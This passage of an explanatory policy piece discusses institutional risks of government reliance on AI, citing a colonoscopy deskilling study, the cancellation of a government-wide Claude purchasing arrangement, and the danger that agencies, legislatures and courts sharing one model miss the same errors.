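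Staff can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall. A public office that cannot find anyone to handle cases without AI is already dependent on it. Other offices could watch for the same decline by having staff handle a few cases unaided every month and tracking their errors.

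Reliance on one supplier is the easiest of these problems to foresee, because it appears in the contracts. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1 through the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency. After the president's order against the company in February 2026, the agency cancelled the arrangement for all three branches. Congress and the courts, which oversee the executive, could still negotiate their own contracts, but the executive's dispute with Anthropic had made Claude harder for them to buy.

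A shared supplier can also give every branch the same blind spot. If an agency uses a model to write a legal justification, a committee uses it to review the justification and a court uses it to summarise the case, all three can miss the same error. Legislatures, courts and auditors should therefore buy at least one model from a different developer and sign the contract themselves. They also need to check which model each product uses, since two products with different names may rely on the same one.
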